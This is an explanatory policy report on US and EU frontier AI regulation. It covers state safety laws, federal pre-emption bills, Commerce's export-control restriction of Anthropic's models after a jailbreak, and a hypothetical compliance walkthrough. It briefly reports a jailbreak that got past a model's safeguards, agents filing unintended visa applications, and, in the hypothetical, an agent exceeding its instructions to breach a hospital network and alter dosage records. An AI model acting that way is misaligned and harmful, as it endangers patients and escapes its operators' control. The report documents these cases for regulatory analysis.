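Whistleblowers may therefore matter more than the reporting duty. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

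If a safety employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard for a civil case, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer with no safety role doesn't get this protection and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to bar any employer from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

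### Audits and penalties

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

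Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's framework and transparency requirements, including that it follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as with financial audits, and normally sends state officials only the redacted report.

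The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. This may be the most useful part, since Virkkunen said that companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing. A company that had failed to monitor its agents would struggle to show that its controls worked.

California has begun by setting standards for outside assessors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties, but one that used none could apparently comply by saying so. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom approved a law on 9 September 2026 covering "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and systems. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described it in a California State Senate press release as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations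 Agency will direct the framework and require the organisations to have suitable expertise.

Newsom also signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. A registered auditor could presumably also work for developers that need an audit in Illinois. If those developers prefer registered auditors, California's standards could influence audits in Illinois, which has no registry of its own.

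Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of these safety and reporting duties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue line, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but they are unlikely to worry the largest developers much. A company might lose more money from customers leaving if a court case showed that it had ignored its own safety framework.

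### Attempts to displace state law

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws because the US Constitution gives valid federal law priority over them. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Congress should replace the state rules, and with what.

The first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in a large 2025 budget bill, would have put nothing in their place. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing it, and on 1 July the Senate struck it out by 99 to 1. The administration tried to include pre-emption in another bill that year and failed again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

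Trump then tried to achieve part of this through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. This threat applied only to the "non-deployment" funds in the $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These are the funds left for purposes other than building networks.

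An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and there is no federal AI statute for it to cite. The funding condition pressures states without needing a court ruling, but it can also be challenged, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. By June, Broadband Breakfast described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had separately objected to plans by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to pre-empt state AI laws.

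On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The phrase allows for some federal duties, but the administration wanted fewer burdens on developers, and the bill that followed in June would have imposed heavier burdens.

That bill was a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June. Under their proposal, states would stop regulating the development of AI models for three years, and in exchange the federal government would regulate the largest developers.

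The federal duties in the draft resembled those of the states, with the same $500 million revenue test and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but they were stricter in some ways. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation for each day it lasted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models with developers on a voluntary basis, would receive $300 million over three years to oversee the rules.

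In return, the draft would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction in the bill between federalising a law and pre-empting it. The line between development and deployment would also have been hard to apply, because some duties, such as assessing a model before release, concern both.

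Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. He objected mainly to the freeze, because states could not respond if new dangers appeared during the three years. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the federal duties were too weak to justify pre-emption. The transparency and auditing duties would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, so developers could not have counted on a single set of national rules for long.

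On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaces this ban with floor pre-emption, which leaves stricter state laws in force.

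### How a floor differs from a ban on new duties

Deadlines for incident reports illustrate the difference. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report, as California does, and Ohio later wanted to require reports within 72 hours, as New York does. Under a ban on new substantive obligations, Ohio couldn't adopt the shorter deadline unless Congress changed the federal law, even if accidents had shown that 15 days was too long. Under floor pre-emption, Ohio could adopt the 72-hour deadline because it protects the public better, but it couldn't replace the federal deadline with one of 30 days.

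The ban's effect on New York, which already has the shorter deadline, is less clear. If "new" obligations are those a state adopts after the federal law, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline but probably couldn't shorten it to 48. If "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, New York would lose the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois could lose its audit requirement too if the federal law didn't include one. Companies and states would probably take the question to court. Under a federal floor, New York could keep its deadline however a court interpreted "new".

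Floor pre-emption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, gives companies less certainty. A developer that must alert New York within 72 hours needs staff and monitoring that can work that fast, and it is unlikely to build a slower system for everyone else. In practice, the strictest state would set the national deadline, and another state could shorten it at any time.

A federal floor also requires someone to decide which of two rules is stricter, which isn't always obvious. New York's 72-hour deadline can be stricter than a federal deadline of 48 hours from confirmation of an incident, because New York's period can begin days earlier, when the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened but hasn't confirmed it.

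### What a patchwork of state laws costs

The main argument for a single federal standard is that companies shouldn't have to follow a different set of AI rules in every state. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

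About $561 billion of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster, not money that companies spend on lawyers and paperwork. That figure depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, how much productivity would rise without them and how much of the gain would reach the Treasury. Broadband Breakfast notes that these assumptions are CCIA's own. An error in the first would carry through the whole calculation.

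The estimate also covers far more than frontier laws. At most two of the 131 laws enacted in 2025, those of California and New York, were comprehensive laws for frontier developers. The others provide little evidence about the cost of the duties that H.R. 9925 would pre-empt. Even if Wagener were right about state AI laws as a whole, most of the savings would come from pre-empting laws that the bill would leave in force.

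Lawyers disagree about how serious the patchwork is for frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois statute as an addition to "an emerging patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same core template. The statutes support the second description better. Their definitions and the ten topics of the safety framework match almost word for word, so one document could largely serve in all three states. A large developer will have extra work with separate agencies, two disclosure statements, different deadlines and the Illinois audit, but it can do most of the underlying safety work once.

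The industry's argument is stronger when applied to the future. New York's office can write its own rules, California will reconsider its definitions every year, and other states don't have to copy the template. CCIA made a similar argument in May 2026, when it warned that a broad Connecticut AI bill risked fragmenting regulation. It asked the governor to veto the bill, but he signed it. Trahan's office also made a case for federal rules that doesn't depend on cost, arguing in June that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and would work better there.

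State leaders reply that they acted because Washington didn't. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Newsom called for action "from every level of government" when he announced the California audit laws, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). On this view, Congress should end the patchwork by passing a good federal law, and blocking state laws first would remove a reason for it to do so.

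The states have also prepared for a federal law. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as their own, and developers that follow it then satisfy the state's reporting duty, though they would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois lets compliance with a suitable federal rule satisfy its whole Act, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits. If Congress passed strict enough duties, these clauses could remove much of the duplication without any pre-emption. Developers may not find this reassuring, because state officials would decide whether the federal rule was strict enough and could withdraw their approval if it stopped meeting the conditions.

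### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' victory in November changes which federal bills could pass. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will chair the committees and control which bills reach a vote. A moratorium with no federal duties in return was already unpopular in a Republican Senate and now has little chance of passing. Trahan's revised bill is the more likely starting point.

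Besides floor pre-emption, that version would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. She had not released the full text by then, so it was unclear how the bill would define which state laws are stricter.

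The Democrats can't pass such a bill alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than they have. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. He has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, and a law that lets California or New York go further hardly fits that description. To win over Trump or enough Republicans, Trahan might have to restore some of the pre-emption she has just removed. The elections also leave in place Executive Order 14365, its task force, and the president's export controls and voluntary agreements with AI companies.

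Democrats haven't agreed on who would write the law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but voters who worry about data centres' electricity use don't necessarily support audits of frontier models.

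The states may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and the new attorneys general could join other states in defending AI laws against the federal government. Some of these states may copy California's law, while others may write stricter ones. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets, so its members will negotiate over three state laws in force instead of one.

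## How the US government restricts models without a statute

Congress has never given a federal agency the power to license AI models. The Commerce Department still put two of the most capable models out of use in June 2026, one of them for almost three weeks. It did this by letter, using export controls, which require a licence before certain goods and technology can reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. Otherwise the Trump administration relies on voluntary testing, requests to individual companies and an accord that six companies signed in September.

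### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. Fable was a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced model that Anthropic made available to few customers because it feared the model's hacking abilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI institute and other outside testers tried to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*.

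Researchers then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagree about the seriousness of the jailbreak. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models shared them.

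On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick hadn't ordered it to cut off Americans.

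Export law suited this problem poorly because it separates people by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, the American would have kept access. Rozenshtein points out that some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards would have lost it.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could vet a group that small, but they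 could not vet everyone who might use Fable, which Anthropic had built for the public.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests to Fable and block dangerous ones. According to The Free Press Journal, the company said the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

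In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. No other developer has these continuing duties. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

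Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

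Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

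Both grounds also apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. A customer who uses Fable over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein says Commerce might have been trying to control the weights, dangerous outputs, or any use of the model.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee in California could count as a "deemed export", the regulations' term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But customers never receive the weights, so this theory covers only some of Anthropic's staff.

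The models' outputs could also be a basis for the restrictions. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying a category of outputs or identifying the controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

The Commerce Department's past statements weigh against treating remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A 2016 BIS rule added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The House of Representatives evidently thought the law had a gap. On 12 January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act,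 which would give BIS authority over remote access, and the bill went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Commerce's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer a capability, access begins to look like a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, work back from object code, the form a computer runs, to the source code programmers write. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so the mere possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem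 to be enough to make access a release.

On 15 June, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. The *Harvard Law Review* essay deserves more weight because it examines the letter's actual grounds, which it judges novel and uncertain.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the company with much less to ask a judge for, so a court may not settle the question soon. Unless a court rules or Congress acts, Commerce can try to restrict another model on the same legal theory.

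### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed his order on voluntary early access, which was supposed to handle such problems by agreement. He had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR described the final text as scaled back.

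Trump gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. They were to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model still in development qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose trusted partners who would receive the model early.

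The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. The tests cover only cyberattacks, whereas Biden's order also covered biological and chemical weapons and loss of control. Because the threshold is classified, a company can't determine on its own whether its model is covered, as it could with a compute threshold. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, nonetheless saw this order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

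OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process while the agencies were still designing it. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, then delayed the full public launch at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

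No licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But OpenAI must have known that the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier. CNA reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a smaller role in these arrangements than its experience with frontier models would suggest. It can advise the Commerce Secretary, but it can't approve or forbid a model. Trump's June order doesn't name it, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the bodies that the NSA and others must consult. During the dispute over Fable, the Center tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic said the Center's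 researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to restrict the model.

### The White House accord

After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. The document is a single page. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

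- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the auditors' reports.

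The accord covers training, which is a strength because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. But every layer of oversight reports to someone inside the company. The auditor's findings go to the board, not to a government office or the public, and the signatories didn't agree on what an auditor has to test or who is qualified to do it. The theme of Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is who audits the auditors. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

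Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which may matter after June.

Other laws might make some of the promises enforceable indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, can act against companies that deceive customers, so it could pursue a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. California penalizes large developers that break their published safety frameworks, and those penalties would also cover any part of the accord that a developer had copied into its framework.

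The companies had no deadlines until they met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first serious evidence of whether the accord has changed anything will come in 2027, and much of it may stay private.

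### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in technology, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) noted. The group has 120 days, until February 2027, to report to the president on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them.

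At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force set up three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the members also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models.

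The task force seems most likely to produce a binding rule on incident reporting. Michael's committee is working on how laboratories should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the group was considering making such reports mandatory because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He rejected the idea that a developer could blame an autonomous agent, saying "If your product does that, you are responsible," and said the government had told the company to help those affected repair their systems.

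That case would probably fall outside the state laws' narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so a federal duty to report it would extend what companies must report. But the task force can't create that duty alone. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but those agencies can act only if a company has broken a law. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

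### The case for discretion and the case against

The administration's strongest argument is speed. Lutnick's letter took effect the day Anthropic received it, and both models were offline that night. A legislature can't act that fast, and even the European Commission, which can restrict a model under the AI Act, has to justify doing so under that statute. Officials could also adjust the restriction as they learned more, by restoring Mythos to vetted users first and releasing Fable once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. On Sacks's account, they used export controls only after Anthropic had refused a request, and the dispute ended in under three weeks with better safeguards and a promise to cooperate.

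Clayton defends the wider approach by arguing that government and laboratories need to talk candidly at each step without delaying development. The technology changes quickly, and any rules Congress had written in 2024 might not have covered the agents that caused trouble in 2026.

Critics say nobody knows what would lead the government to use this power. The government published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it will restrict a model, so OpenAI or Google could not learn from Anthropic's case how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic argued that applying the same test to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, so a government that can switch off a model over any one of them can switch off every model.

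Without a standard, outsiders also can't tell a security decision from a political one. Earlier in 2026 the administration had tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting in court over its exclusion from Pentagon work when the letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of hostility, because they also had a specific report about Fable from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. But a published test, applied to every developer, would have made it much easier to address the suspicion that they did.

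Anthropic also had no obvious neutral body to turn to. It got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them, partly in exchange for new commitments. The voluntary testing system offers no more protection, because section 5(c) of Trump's June order prevents anyone from enforcing any part of it against the government in court.

The order also harmed security. Companies that were using the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost access without warning, a harm that CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, emphasises. Foreign governments lost access too. When access returned, officials helped decide who got it first. A bank or hospital left off the list had to defend itself with weaker tools than those on it, and had no published criteria it could use to challenge its exclusion.

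Many of these critics don't object to the power itself. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" available. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

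Commerce could address part of the criticism without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish an export control listing the technical features of the models it is worried about, so that every developer can tell which models are covered. That would supply the missing criteria, but if remote access is not an export, the control would have the same legal weakness as the letter.

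## One model taken through both systems

A hypothetical US company with a turnover of €20 billion trains two language models, one after the other, and sells access to both in California and the EU. It has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. After the company releases the second model, an agent running on it injures a hospital patient, and the company reports the incident late.

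### Estimating the training compute

The company first has to work out which thresholds each model will cross. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Text that the model trains on twice counts twice. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total number of parameters in their formula for dense models. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. Including the parameters a token skips would make the estimate too high, because they do no arithmetic for that token.

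The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

The company's smaller model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The larger has 200 billion and trains on 100 trillion.

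- Smaller model: 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵
- Larger model: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The smaller model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. In the EU, the company has all the duties that come with systemic risk. In California it has no duties under SB 53 yet, despite its revenue, because it hasn't started training a model large enough to make it a frontier developer. The larger model is above both thresholds.

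The company can check these figures against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission rates the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the larger model would need about 28,000 H100s for 100 days.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. For the larger model, that gives a range from 8.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but its lower end is below California's. SB 53 doesn't provide a margin of error or prescribe a method of calculation. A company this close to California's threshold would be wise to assume that the law applies, especially as any later training adds to the total.

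### Where the estimate fails

The formula is accurate only if the token count covers all the training. Developers now often have a model write many answers to practice problems and then train it on the best ones. Suppose the smaller model writes 50 trillion tokens of answers and the company trains it on 5 trillion of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so writing the answers takes 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and training on the selected ones takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The total rises from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

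The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 50 trillion tokens, including the discarded ones, unless the data is publicly accessible. SB 53 counts compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether to include the compute used to generate practice answers. The same model could therefore have a different compute total under each law, which would matter for a model just below 10²⁶ operations.

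The company could also distil the larger model into a small one. Suppose the small model has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens that the larger model generates. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission doesn't add the compute that trained the larger model, so the total is 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the EU threshold. Yet the small model may have acquired much of the ability of a model trained with over twenty times as much compute. The Commission could still designate the small model as posing systemic risk.

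The formula leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. If the company lets the larger model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, each answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the training total is still 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly makes up for this by including running a model with more computation among the changes that can require a company to update its model report. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment before customers get the improved version. In California, a company has to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but it decides in its own safety framework what counts as substantial.

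### Notification and training

Suppose the company allocates its chips to the larger model on 1 February 2027. It knows from its plans that the model will pass 10²⁵, so it has to notify the Commission by 15 February, before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.2 × 10²⁶, and explains how the company calculated it.

The company could argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. It also takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it twelvefold. The company's duties continue while officials consider the argument. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, and this model will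 go on it.

Under the Code, the company must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 15 March) and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

California does not require the company to report that training has begun. The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, and it must have a published framework that applies to the model. AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not specify when the framework must be in place relative to training. State officials might first learn of the model from the company's regular summary of risks from internal use.

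### Documents and release

The company releases the model on 1 September 2027. It doesn't need permission from either authority, but in each jurisdiction it must describe the risks to the authority or the public.

The company sends the AI Office the model report by that day and may redact only what national-security law requires. The report must include the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Separately, the company completes the documentation, copyright policy and training summary that the Act requires for general-purpose models.

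In California, the company publishes a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. The company has to keep any text it redacts for five years but doesn't have to send that text to the state.

European officials therefore see much more of the evidence than Californian officials do. But the public has a firmer right to information under California's law, which requires publication in every case. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "as necessary".

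### The incident

On 4 October 2027 the company learns that an agent running on the model went beyond its instructions, broke into a Belgian hospital's network and altered dosage records. A patient received the wrong dose and was seriously ill for a week. The hospital has since restored the records.

The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health but only five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by 9 October. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure doesn't apply because the disruption wasn't irreversible. Until the company resolves the incident, it has to send an update at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 30 November, its final report, including an analysis of the root cause, is due by 29 January 2028.

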